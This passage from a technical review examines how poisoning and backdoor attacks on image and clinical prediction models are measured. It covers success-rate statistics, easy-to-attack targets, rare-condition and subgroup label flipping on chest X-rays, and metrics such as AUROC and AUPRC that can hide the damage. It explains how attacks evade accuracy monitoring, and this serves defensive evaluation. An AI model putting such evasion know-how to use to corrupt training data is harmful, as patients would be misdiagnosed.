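With 1% of the images poisoned, convex polytope was the strongest attack on the smallest dataset and the weakest on the largest. This is good evidence that a percentage alone does not describe an attacker's budget. But convex polytope succeeded far less often on the largest dataset despite having a hundred times as many poisoned images, so the result does not show that a fixed number of poisoned items is enough at any dataset size. In the benchmark's own transfer setting, no attack's success rate rose or fell steadily with dataset size.

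### How many trials are enough

A success rate from a limited number of trials is partly luck. Schwarzschild and colleagues measure the uncertainty by the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N)

where p is the observed success rate and N the number of trials. For an attack that succeeds 80% of the time, 30 trials give √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points. With 100 trials, the standard error is 4.0 points. The true rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the observed one, so the 30 trials are compatible with anything from about 65% to 95%, and the 100 trials with 72% to 88%.

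| Observed success rate | Standard error, 10 trials | 30 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 15.8 points | 9.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 80% | 12.6 points | 7.3 points | 4.0 points |
| 90% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points | 3.0 points |

The original feature-collision paper used 30 trials per experiment, the convex-polytope paper used 50, and the hidden-trigger backdoor paper used 10 on CIFAR-10. Halving the sampling error in the measured success rate takes four times as many trials, and each trial requires training a model.

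The difference between two attacks' success rates is less certain than either rate, because both rates contain error. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For two attacks that each succeed about half the time, this standard error is 13 percentage points with 30 trials per attack and 7 with 100. With 30 trials each, even a gap of 25 points could be due to chance.

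Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51%, a drop of about seven standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. The ranking on TinyImageNet with training from scratch is uncertain. Bullseye polytope scored 44% and the *Witches' Brew* attack 32%, but with 25 trials each, the 12-point gap is smaller than its standard error of almost 14 points.

The formula wrongly gives an error of zero when an attack never succeeds. Schwarzschild and colleagues set p to one half whenever there are fewer than five successes or failures, which yields the largest possible error. Convex polytope had no successes in the 25 TinyImageNet trials, but this does not show that the attack is harmless, because an attack with a true success rate of 11% would also fail in all 25 trials about one time in 20.

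All this assumes that the trials are independent, but training runs on the same poisoned data are not. Geiping and colleagues trained 80 models for each CIFAR-10 result, but used only ten targets. If the choice of target fully determined the outcome, the 80 runs would contain no more information than ten, and the standard error at a 50% success rate would be 16 percentage points rather than 6. They therefore average the eight runs for each target before calculating the error from the ten averages. Backdoor tests have a similar problem. Putting the trigger on 1,000 X-rays measures one trained model precisely, but provides little evidence of whether the backdoor would work if the model were trained again.

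### Easy and hard targets

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (revised September 2026) that an average success rate can mislead, even when more trials make it more precise. They ran the *Witches' Brew* attack on the first 100 test images of planes in CIFAR-10. They tried all nine wrong classes for each image, for a total of 900 attacks, and trained eight models per attack with 1% of the data poisoned.

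The average success rate was 78.9%. Of the 900 attacks, 58.7% worked in all eight runs, while 17.4% worked in three or fewer (less than 40%). If every attack had a 79% chance of working on each run, about 15% would work all eight times and only about 1% would work three times or fewer. Random variation alone therefore cannot explain the spread, although it exaggerates it a little. An attack that works 90% of the time has a 43% chance of working eight times in a row, so some of the attacks that worked in all eight runs would sometimes fail if run more times.

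The choice of targets may also help explain why published rates for the same attack differ so much. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose random targets from all classes and measured 45% on the same network design that Xu and colleagues used. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports 35% over 100 tests on CIFAR-10. That rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance cannot explain the gap between 35% and 79%. Training procedures also differed, so the targets are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

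Xu and colleagues propose ways to predict which targets are easy without running any attack. The simplest is ergodic prediction accuracy, the share of correct answers that clean models give for an image over the whole course of training:

EPA = (number of correct predictions) / (M × N)

M is the number of models, each starting from different random parameters, and N is the number of passes through the training data. Each model makes one prediction per image after each pass, so the 100 models and 40 passes used for CIFAR-10 gave 4,000 predictions per image. An image whose predicted label keeps changing is thought to lie near the boundary between two classes, where a small push is enough to change its label. For example, attacks succeeded 22% of the time on a car image with an EPA of 0.999, 90% on one with 0.68, and 99% on one with 0.03. Among plane images, attacks succeeded 47% of the time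 on the 50 with the highest EPA and 94% on the 50 with the lowest.

A model's confidence at the end of training is no substitute for EPA. In one comparison, the clean model's average confidence was above 99.8% for both groups of plane images, but the attack succeeded on 47% of the group with the higher EPA and 91% of the group with the lower EPA. A hospital therefore could not find its vulnerable patients by looking for uncertain scores.

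EPA does not take account of which wrong answer the attacker wants. For that, Xu and colleagues define the poisoning distance, which starts from a clean model with parameters w:

δ = the smallest η > 0 for which the model with parameters w − η × g gives the target the attacker's label

Here g is the gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to make the attacker's label more likely for the target. The distance is the length of the single step needed to flip the answer, so a longer distance should mean a harder attack. For ships, the average distance was 0.119 for the wrong class that was hardest to induce, where 67% of attacks succeeded, and 0.085 for the easiest, where 93% succeeded. But for horses, the easier class had the longer distance.

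These measures work better at the extremes than in between. Among 200 randomly chosen images of planes, the correlation between EPA and the success of the *Witches' Brew* attack was only −0.14, so EPA explained about 2% of the variation. For bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.51, which explained 26%. EPA failed on TinyImageNet, where in one test the attack succeeded on 66% of the images with high EPA and 25% of those with low EPA, the opposite of the prediction. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images, 500 per class. Hospital archives hold fewer images than that for many rare diseases, so clinical researchers would need to check EPA against real attacks before relying on it.

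### Whose worst case?

Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluators report success on the hardest targets. They call this a worst-case evaluation, and it is the worst case for the attacker. This makes sense as a test of an attack's strength, since a method that succeeds on half of the most resistant images will probably succeed on most others.

For a hospital, by contrast, the worst case is the patient whose result is easiest to corrupt. For the planes, that would mean reporting 94% instead of 47%. If a benchmark published only the lower number, a buyer could mistake it for the maximum risk. Xu and colleagues advise defenders to protect the easiest targets first, so their method can produce the figure a hospital needs.

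The relevant success rate also depends on whether the attacker can choose the target. An attacker who only wants to discredit a model can pick the easiest patient to target, while one who wants to harm a particular patient is limited to that patient, who may be easy or hard to target. A benchmark that reports the full spread of success rates across targets covers both cases.

The clean model often gets the targets that are easiest to attack wrong anyway. Xu and colleagues found that it already gave the attacker's answer in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and wrong class, and they removed these before comparing poisoning distances. In a two-class clinical test, every patient the clean model misses would count as a successful attack, even without any poison. The invented figures below show the share of training runs in which the model misses each of three patients with pneumonia.

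| Patient | Clean models | Poisoned models | Added by the attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear signs of pneumonia | 1% | 40% | 39 points |
| Faint signs | 20% | 95% | 75 points |
| Signs almost always missed | 90% | 99% | 9 points |

The attack succeeds most often on the third patient, but it does the most damage to the second, whom the clean model usually diagnoses correctly. A clinical benchmark should therefore train several clean models as well as several poisoned ones, and report the clean and poisoned rates for each target.

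Vulnerability to poisoning differs between groups of cases as well as between individual cases. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found large differences between subgroups of the Adult dataset, even when the subgroups were related in meaning and matched on several numerical properties. A result for one patient group may therefore not hold for another that seems similar.

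### What 2026 comparisons still test on

Most of this evidence comes from tests on small photographs of planes, cats and trucks, and much of the work from 2026 still uses similar images. Xu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, with attacks from the 2021 benchmark. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* runs its main tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* uses handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.

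*BackdoorBench* (2024) covers 20 attacks and 32 defences, in 11,492 pairings across four datasets. *TARE* (2026) uses the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from *BackdoorBench*, and argues that researchers should judge how much a defence harms a model by comparing the defended model with a twin that was never poisoned.

Tamang's study includes chest X-rays, but at 28 by 28 pixels they are too coarse for a radiologist to read. *BAPLe++* is closer to clinical practice because its X-rays come from collections such as MIMIC and RSNA18. It averages success rates over every class that an attacker might choose. This is reasonable on CIFAR-10, where mistaking a cat for a dog is no worse than the reverse, but on chest X-rays it combines attacks that hide disease with attacks that cause false alarms.

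## Rare-condition error and the limits of overall accuracy

As the pneumonia example showed, a model can miss many more patients while its overall accuracy barely changes. The rarer the disease, the less accuracy can fall. If patients with the disease make up a share b of the test cases, then

fall in accuracy = b × (fall in sensitivity) + (1 − b) × (fall in accuracy on everyone else)

If an attack harms only patients with the disease, specificity does not change, and accuracy can fall by at most b, the share of test patients who have the disease. For example, if 1% of test patients have the disease, an attack that makes the model miss all of them lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. The exact limit is slightly lower, at b times the clean model's sensitivity, because an attack cannot cause the model to miss cases it already missed.

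### 10,000 patients, 300 of them ill

In this invented example, 3% of patients have the disease and specificity is 95%. The attack cuts sensitivity from 90% to 45%.

| | Clean reference model | Poisoned model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ill, flagged | 270 | 135 |
| Ill, missed | 30 | 165 |
| Healthy, flagged | 485 | 485 |
| Healthy, cleared | 9,215 | 9,215 |
| Accuracy | 94.85% | 93.50% |

The poisoned model misses 135 more patients, yet its accuracy falls by only 1.35 percentage points. A program that labeled every patient healthy would be 97% accurate, higher than either model. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the rarer the condition, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy by classifying everyone as low-risk.

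Testers can sometimes detect a small fall in accuracy. If they measure both accuracies on separate sets of 10,000 patients, the difference has a standard error of about 0.33 points. A fall of 1.35 points is four times that, so testers with a clean reference model would notice the change. With 1,000 patients per set, the standard error is about one point, and the same fall could easily be due to chance. A hospital that buys a model usually has no clean reference model, so it would see only an accuracy of 93.5% and have no reason to worry.

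The limit also depends on everyone else's results staying the same. If the attack harms other patients too, as random label flipping does, accuracy can fall much further. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* reports that a 20% poison rate lowered one simple model's accuracy on handwritten digits by 7.05 points and its macro-F1, which averages the scores for each class with equal weight, by 7.16. The paper cites the similar drops as a sign that the damage was spread across the digits. This is weak evidence, because the ten digits are about equally common and damage to a single digit would also have lowered both measures.

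Poisoning may also improve results for healthy patients, because a model that learns from ill patients labelled as healthy may flag fewer people overall and so raise fewer false alarms. If specificity in the example rose to 97%, the poisoned model would still miss 165 ill patients, but its accuracy would be 95.44%, higher than the clean model's. A monitoring system that checks only for falls in accuracy would not detect the poisoning.

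### An experiment with vehicle sounds

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) states the accuracy bound and tests an attack on a rare class in a non-clinical setting. Dahme trained a small neural network to identify vehicles from about 9,600 recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. After Dahme changed 48 labels from "truck" to "car", the model classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs. Overall accuracy was 87.6% before and after the attack.

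The result is consistent with the bound, but it is puzzling that accuracy did not fall at all. If the clean model had recognised nearly all the trucks, misclassifying them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Either the clean model already misclassified many trucks, or the poisoned model did better on other vehicles. Dahme reports that the clean model mistook almost no trucks for cars, but not how many it identified correctly, so it is unclear how much harm the poisoning did. The test set also had few trucks; one reported success rate, 94.87%, matches 37 out of 39.

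How much an attack on a rare class lowers overall accuracy depends on that class's share of the test set, where testers measure accuracy. Dahme instead defines b as the class's share of the training data and concludes that attacks on rare classes are "provably invisible" to accuracy monitoring. If half the test recordings were of trucks, the same failure could lower accuracy by almost 50 points.

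A second experiment shows how a rare class can make a backdoor test misleading. Dahme flipped the same number of truck labels and also added a trigger to those recordings. The model then classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars, both with and without the trigger. The 48 poisoned recordings were about 26% of the trucks in the training data, and Dahme argues that too few clean ones remained for the model to learn what a truck sounds like. In a clinical test, a high attack success rate on a rare disease could likewise reflect a general failure to recognise the disease. Testers can check this by running the poisoned model on data from the same ill patients with and without the trigger.

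### Rare presentations within one diagnosis

A rare condition is one that few patients in the test set have. A rare presentation is an unusual form of a condition that may itself be common, such as a barely visible hip fracture. A small patient group, such as women under 40, includes both healthy and ill people, so an attack can harm it through false alarms as well as missed disease. Sensitivity for a condition shows whether an attack has reduced detection of that condition overall, but it can hide reduced detection of a rare presentation, just as overall accuracy can hide reduced detection of a rare condition.

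AUROC has the same weakness. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write it as

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

The average runs over all patients with the condition. For each of them, t is the patient's score, and FPR(t) is the share of healthy patients who score higher. Each ill patient therefore contributes the share of healthy patients who score lower, and all ill patients count equally. If testers sort the ill patients by presentation, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

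AUROC = w₁ × AUROC₁ + w₂ × AUROC₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of ill patients with the first presentation, and AUROC₁ compares those patients with all the healthy ones. Suppose a presentation makes up 5% of the ill patients, and an attack lowers its AUROC from 0.95 to 0.50 while the other presentations stay at 0.95. The overall AUROC falls by only 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225, to 0.9275.

AUROC for a condition weights each group of ill patients by its share of all patients with that condition, so healthy patients do not dilute the result. It can therefore reveal damage to a whole condition, however rare, as long as testers calculate it for that condition alone. Averaging over conditions dilutes the result again. In CXR14, a public collection of chest X-rays labeled for 14 conditions, if AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.50 for one condition, the mean over all 14 would fall by only 0.032.

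Models can do badly on a rare presentation without any attack. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that looks for pneumothorax, or air around the lung, in CXR14. Its overall AUROC was 0.87, but it scored 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 on those who did not. A drain is the treatment for pneumothorax, so the model did worst on the untreated patients, who are in the most danger. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. (The weighted average of 0.94 and 0.77 would be about 0.91, so the three figures may not come from exactly the same comparison.)

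In the same paper, a hip fracture model had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures. Its sensitivity was 90.0% on the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% on the 81 cervical fractures (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone). If an attack made this model miss all 38 subtle fractures, its overall sensitivity would still be about 93%.

Testers can report results for a presentation only if they know which patients have it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always match the recorded patient information, and an attacker could choose a presentation that nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such subsets: having a radiologist label subtypes in advance, having a radiologist review the model's errors for patterns, and having an algorithm group the images. They discovered the problem with chest drains through the error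 review. When the algorithm grouped pneumothorax images, drains appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error group and 84% of those in a low-error group. On X-rays of bones and joints, the algorithm separated the subtypes poorly.

### Which measures show the damage

The table applies several measures to the 10,000 patients in the earlier example.

| Measure | Clean reference model | Poisoned model |
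|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 94.85% | 93.50% |
| Share of cleared patients who are healthy | 99.7% | 98.2% |
| Sensitivity | 90.0% | 45.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 70.0% |
| Precision | 35.8% | 21.8% |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.0216 | 0.0081 |

Sensitivity for each condition shows the damage most directly. But a model that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100%, so testers need to report specificity as well and use the same threshold before and after the attack.

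With two classes, balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the number of healthy patients does not affect it. It gives the two equal weight, although Van Calster and colleagues note that they are almost never equally important in medicine. With more classes, a large drop in sensitivity for one class again has only a small effect on the average. If there are ten conditions and sensitivity for one falls by 45 points while the others stay the same, balanced accuracy falls by 4.5 points.

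Net benefit takes account of the relative costs of a missed disease and a false alarm:

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of patients, and t is the estimated risk at which doctors would act. In an example from Van Calster and colleagues, surgeons treating a suspected ovarian tumour choose the more extensive operation whenever the risk of cancer is at least 10%, which means they accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. A false positive then counts one ninth as much as a true positive. In the invented example, net benefit and accuracy both fall by 0.0135. But a model that flags nobody has a net benefit of zero, so the attack removes more than 60% of the model's value.

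Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity (also called recall) at every threshold, and the area under the curve is called AUPRC. For a model that guesses at random, AUPRC equals the prevalence, so AUPRC depends on how common the condition is in the test set.

Many researchers prefer AUPRC for rare conditions. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, gives an example in which AUROC is 0.95 but average precision, a common estimate of AUPRC, is only 0.32. The AUROC suggests near-perfect performance, while average precision is low because many of the flagged patients are false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues reply that the two measures capture different things, and that nothing justifies calling AUROC misleading. McDermott and colleagues found 424 publications stating that AUPRC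 is better when one class is rare, 167 of which cited no source for the claim.

McDermott and colleagues' formula for AUPRC shows where it differs from AUROC:

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(t) / F(t)]

F(t) is the share of all patients, ill or healthy, who score above t. Few patients score above a high t, so dividing by F(t) gives extra weight to ranking mistakes near the top.

Suppose a model ranks ten patients by risk, and the two ill ones come second and ninth. Average precision is (1/2 + 2/9) / 2 = 0.361. Moving the ill patient in second place up to first raises it to 0.611, while moving the one in ninth place up to eighth raises it only to 0.375. Either change raises AUROC by 0.0625.

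An attack that lowers the scores of patients with faint signs, who already scored low, may have little effect on AUPRC. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC where missed disease is costly, as in cancer screening. They prove that AUPRC can favour patient groups in which the condition is more common. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that precision-recall curves are imprecise when the sample is small and one class is rare, as is usual in tests of rare conditions. AUPRC is still useful for detecting attacks that cause false alarms, but is a poor choice as the only measure of missed disease.

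The journal version of Van Calster and colleagues' guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four items as essential to report: AUROC, a plot comparing predicted risks with observed outcomes, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the condition. The last plot could help in a poisoning test because it would show a cluster of ill patients with very low predicted risks even if the averages looked normal.

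### A backdoor in intensive care records

*Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (2022), an early clinical study by Joe, Park and colleagues, shows how AUPRC works in a poisoning test. The researchers attacked four kinds of model that use 17 measurements, such as blood pressure, from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. The data came from MIMIC-III, a public set of hospital records. The trigger was a particular pattern of missing measurements. In one version of the attack, it made survivors look likely to die, and in the other, it made dying patients look likely to survive. The researchers ran each experiment ten times.

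With 2% of the training data poisoned, AUPRC fell by as much as 0.45 on records with the trigger, but by an average of only about 0.01 on ordinary records. The models' predicted risks for ordinary patients also stayed close to those of the clean models.

Deaths made up 11.5% of the test cases, so random guessing would give an AUPRC of 0.115. The poisoned models scored below that on records with the trigger, which means they ranked patients worse than chance. It is hard to tell how much worse from AUPRC, because even the worst possible model, which ranks every dying patient below every survivor, would score about 0.06. That is only about 0.055 below guessing, while the same difference on AUROC is 0.5.

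In the version that hid deaths, a poison rate of 5% also reduced performance on ordinary records. Deaths were 13.5% of the training data, and the attack relabelled only those cases, so poisoning 5% of all the data meant relabelling 37% of the deaths. The models had too few correctly labelled deaths left to learn from. With a rarer condition, a much lower poison rate would have the same effect.

Death was not a rare outcome in these records, and the study used small models by today's standards. Its results are therefore better evidence of how AUPRC behaves than of how vulnerable current clinical models are.

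### How little 20 cases can show

The right measure is of limited use if the test set contains few patients with the condition. Suppose a poisoned model finds the disease in all 20 patients who have it. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of seeing no misses in n patients is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

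If none of 20 patients has a complication, the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the complication rate is 13.9%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) recommends that surgeons who report no complications use the "rule of three", which puts the limit at about 3/n, or 15% for 20 patients.

| Patients with the condition, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate | Patients to test if 1 in 1,000 has the condition |
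|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 13.9% | 20,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 300,000 |

Even a small sample can reveal large effects. With 20 cases per model, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 45% is about 3.5 times its standard error. A fall from 90% to 75% is only 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance, even though the model misses two and a half times as many patients. Testing both models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise. Adding more X-rays of the same patients helps less than adding new patients, because the extra images are not independent cases. CXR14, for example, contains 112,120 images from only 30,805 patients.

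Small samples can produce strange results. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment*, which did not involve poisoning, reports that experienced intensive care doctors had an average balanced accuracy of 0.773 for pneumothorax findings on good-quality X-rays and 0.986 on poor-quality ones. Doctors are unlikely to read worse images more accurately, and the paper cautions that there were few positive cases after the images were split by quality. The language models scored 0.500 on both, the same as a model that never reported a pneumothorax.

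In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends reporting confidence intervals for every performance estimate and separate results for subgroups, including by disease severity. As an example of a limitation that manufacturers should disclose, it describes a training set with only a few patients who had a rare presentation.

### Enriched test sets and their cost

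Testers can add known cases to a test set to include more ill patients without testing hundreds of thousands of people. In its 2022 guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images, the FDA permits such enriched test sets, partly because testing in ordinary practice may be impractical when a disease is very rare. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) likewise advises that each clinically relevant subset be large enough to give statistically meaningful results.

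Enriching a test set with ill patients changes every measure that depends on prevalence. Suppose testers use the 300 ill patients from the earlier example but only 300 of the healthy ones. With equal numbers, accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy, and the attack lowers it from 92.5% to 70.0%. The clean model's precision is 94.7% on this test set, compared with 35.8% at the true prevalence. A hospital that relied on the higher figure would expect one in 19 flagged patients to be healthy, but in practice almost two in three would be.

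Testers can correct precision with an outside estimate of prevalence:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The correction is sensitive to small errors in specificity, and testing fewer healthy patients makes those errors larger. With 300 healthy patients, a measured specificity of 95% is compatible with a true value between about 92.5% and 97.5%. At a prevalence of 3%, precision could then be from 27% to 53%. Enrichment therefore improves the estimate of how many ill patients the attack causes the model to miss, but worsens the estimate of how many false alarms it causes, unless testers also keep many healthy patients.

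The added cases may also differ from the patients a hospital normally sees. Cases from a specialist centre may come from different scanners or show more advanced disease, in which case the benchmark could miss an attack that targets early disease. The FDA calls the absence of important kinds of patient "spectrum bias". It also warns that doctors may read images differently if they realise that a test contains unusually many ill patients. This would matter in a study of whether doctors catch a poisoned model's mistakes, but it does not affect a model tested alone.

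The FDA advises against choosing the added cases based on how the software performs on them. In a poisoning benchmark, adding patients because the attack worked on them would exaggerate the harm, and adding only those whom the poisoned model still diagnosed correctly would hide it. The agency also discourages repeatedly using the same test cases, since developers can gradually tune a model to them. Benchmarks for rare conditions are especially prone to this problem because replacement cases are hard to find.

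## Worst-subgroup error

A model can find most patients with pneumonia and still miss most of the young women who have it. To detect this, testers calculate the error rate for each patient group separately. The worst-subgroup error is the highest of these rates:

worst-subgroup error = max(e₁, e₂, …, e_K)

Here e₁ to e_K are the error rates in K groups. For missed disease, these are false negative rates. The gap is the highest rate minus the lowest. The added error is the rise in one group's rate compared with the clean reference model's rate for the same group.

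### Three measures of the same attack

In this invented example, an attacker flips pneumonia labels for women under 40. The table shows the share of pneumonia cases the model misses.

| | Clean reference model | Poisoned model | Added error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women under 40 | 10% | 28% | 18 points |
| Men under 40 | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Patients over 80 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Worst-subgroup error | 30% | 30% | |
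| Gap | 20 points | 15 points | |

The poisoned model misses almost three times as many young women with pneumonia as the clean model. The worst-subgroup error stays the same because the model still does worst on patients over 80. The gap in error between subgroups narrows, so a tester who used it to measure fairness would record an improvement. Of these measures, only the increase in a subgroup's error after poisoning shows the damage.

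But readers could not tell from the added error alone that the clean model already misses 30% of the oldest patients. A benchmark should therefore report each group's error rate under both models so that readers can calculate all three measures.

The worst-subgroup error also depends on which groups the tester can identify. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) reports the worst group's false negative rate for rare findings in two chest X-ray collections. The one drawn from MIMIC records sex, age, race and insurance, while VinDr-CXR does not record race or insurance. Adding a group can raise the worst-subgroup error but never lower it, so the same model may look worse on a dataset with fuller records.

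### An attack on 17 patient groups

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) carried out this kind of attack on 26,684 frontal chest X-rays from the public RSNA Pneumonia Detection Challenge dataset. They targeted 17 groups one at a time: two sexes, five age brackets and the ten combinations of sex and age. For each group, they changed 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pneumonia labels to "no finding".

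They trained DenseNet121, a standard image network, with five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data in five different ways and training a model on each. In all, they trained more than 500 models. They flipped labels in the training and validation data but kept the test labels correct.

They measured the false negative rate and the false omission rate, which is the share of cleared patients who actually have the disease:

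false omission rate = false negatives / (false negatives + true negatives)

The false omission rate is the risk that a patient the model has cleared is ill, but it depends on prevalence. Suppose a model misses 30% of ill patients in each of two groups and correctly clears 90% of the healthy ones. If 10% of the first group and 40% of the second have pneumonia, the false omission rates are 3.6% and 18.2%. The false negative rate is 30% in both groups, so it is better for comparing how well the model detects disease in different groups.

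Kulkarni and colleagues report that the attacks reduced the model's performance for every group they targeted. They left patients over 80 out of the main results because the test set had only 50 X-rays from that group, which was too small a sample.

The harm often spread to similar patients. An attack on patients aged 60 to 80 also affected those aged 40 to 60, and an attack on males up to age 20 also affected females of the same age. A tester who checked only the targeted group would underestimate the damage.

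### What the vulnerability score measures

To compare groups, Kulkarni and colleagues devised a vulnerability score. They take the difference between a group's false negative rate and the overall rate, and fit a logistic curve to show how it changes as they flip more labels:

f(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α − βr))

Here r is the share of the group's pneumonia labels that they flipped, and α and β are the curve's best-fit parameters. The score is the slope, β. They interpret a positive score as harm to the group relative to the overall model, and a higher score as greater vulnerability.

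A logistic curve always lies between 0 and 1, and the stated fitting method is the standard one for yes-or-no outcomes. A difference between two error rates can be negative, so it must have been converted before the curve was fitted, but the published formula doesn't show how.

The results for men and women hint at how the score was calculated. When the researchers targeted women, the score was 3.91 for women and −3.91 for men. When they targeted men, it was 3.59 for men and −3.59 for women. The overall rate is a weighted average of the two sexes' rates, so whenever women are above it, men are below it. The slopes would therefore be exact opposites if the researchers recorded only whether each group was above the overall rate, or if they rescaled each group's differences to run from 0 to 1. Raw differences would do so only if the test set had equal numbers of ill men and women.

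Both conversions discard the size of the harm. If the outcome is yes or no, two groups that start one point better than average and cross the average at the same flipping rate get the same score, even if one ends up one point worse than average and the other 60 points worse. A group that was already worse than average would score close to zero however much the attack harmed it.

This could explain some odd results. Patients over 80 scored only 0.89, even though their average false negative rate differed greatly from the overall rate. Kulkarni and colleagues say this score may be wrong because of small samples and large variation. When they targeted females up to age 20, that group scored −0.18, although they say the attack reduced performance for every targeted group. Males of the same age scored 1.99 under the same attack.

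The score is weak evidence about which groups are most vulnerable. The increase in error at each flipping rate would be more informative because it shows how many more patients the model misses.

### Tests on two other X-ray collections

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested the poisoned models on 191,023 frontal X-rays from CheXpert and 230,711 from MIMIC, without altering the labels. The table gives the vulnerability score of the targeted group.

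| Targeted group | RSNA | CheXpert | MIMIC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Aged 0–20 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| Aged 20–40 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Aged 60–80 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |
| Men aged 20–40 | 2.19 | 3.24 | 2.41 |
| Women aged 40–60 | 2.30 | 1.49 | 1.84 |

Most scores stayed positive, so the harm carried over to patients from other hospitals. This suggests that the models learned to connect general features of the group, such as female anatomy, with "no finding". Because of the problems with the score, the table is better evidence that the harm carried over than of how large it was.

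The exception is the attack on patients up to age 20. Kulkarni and colleagues explain that the other two collections contain no children, so a hospital that tested the model on them would miss the attack. They also warn that their models, trained on a fairly small dataset, may generalise poorly for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

### Is the attack undetectable?

The paper's full title calls the attacks "undetectable". In slides about the work, Kulkarni and colleagues put the word in quotation marks and equate it with selectivity, meaning the attack harms the targeted group without affecting the overall model. In this sense, an attack is undetectable to someone who looks only at overall performance.

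An attack is unlikely to harm a large group without visibly raising the overall error rate. Women make up 41% of the test set. If they also make up 41% of the ill patients, and an attack raises their false negative rate from 10% to 60%, the overall false negative rate rises by about 20 points. Males up to age 20 make up 5% of the test set, and under the same assumption, the same harm to them would raise the overall rate by only 2.5 points. As with rare conditions, small groups are the easiest to harm without a visible effect on the overall rate.

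The researchers measured the damage with an audit by sex and age. Such an audit can reveal it only if the attacker has not also altered the test labels.

The larger attacks would also leave traces in the data. If an attacker flipped every pneumonia label for women, the archive would contain no women with pneumonia, and a count of diagnoses by sex would expose the attack. Flipping 5% of those labels would lower the recorded prevalence from, say, 20% to 19%, which could easily go unnoticed.

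Many developers do not publish results by group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of FDA-approved medical AI devices in which fewer than 19% had results for age groups and fewer than 4% had any information on race or ethnicity. A hospital that relies on published figures therefore often could not detect the attack, even though it is detectable in principle.

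### Groups the model can tell apart

An attack can confine its harm to the targeted group only if the model can recognise that group's members. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, call this property subgroup separability. They measure it by training a second model to predict the group from the image and calculating its AUROC.

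They explain the effect by writing a model's prediction as a weighted average:

P(disease | image) = sum over groups of P(disease | image, group) × P(group | image)

If the image reveals the group, one weight is close to 1 and the model can learn a separate rule for each group. Otherwise, the model has to use the same mixture of rules for everyone.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an attacker flips a share r of the positive labels in a group that contains a share s of all ill patients. Where a clean model would estimate a risk of p, the poisoned model estimates:

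- (1 − r) × p for members of the group, if the model can recognise them
- (1 − r × s) × p for everyone, if it cannot

In the invented archive used earlier, the attacker flipped half of the pneumonia labels for women under 40, who made up 2% of the pneumonia cases. If the model can recognise young women, it halves their estimated risk and, with a threshold of 50%, would flag almost none of them. If it cannot recognise them, it lowers everyone's estimated risk by 1%, which would hardly change any diagnoses.

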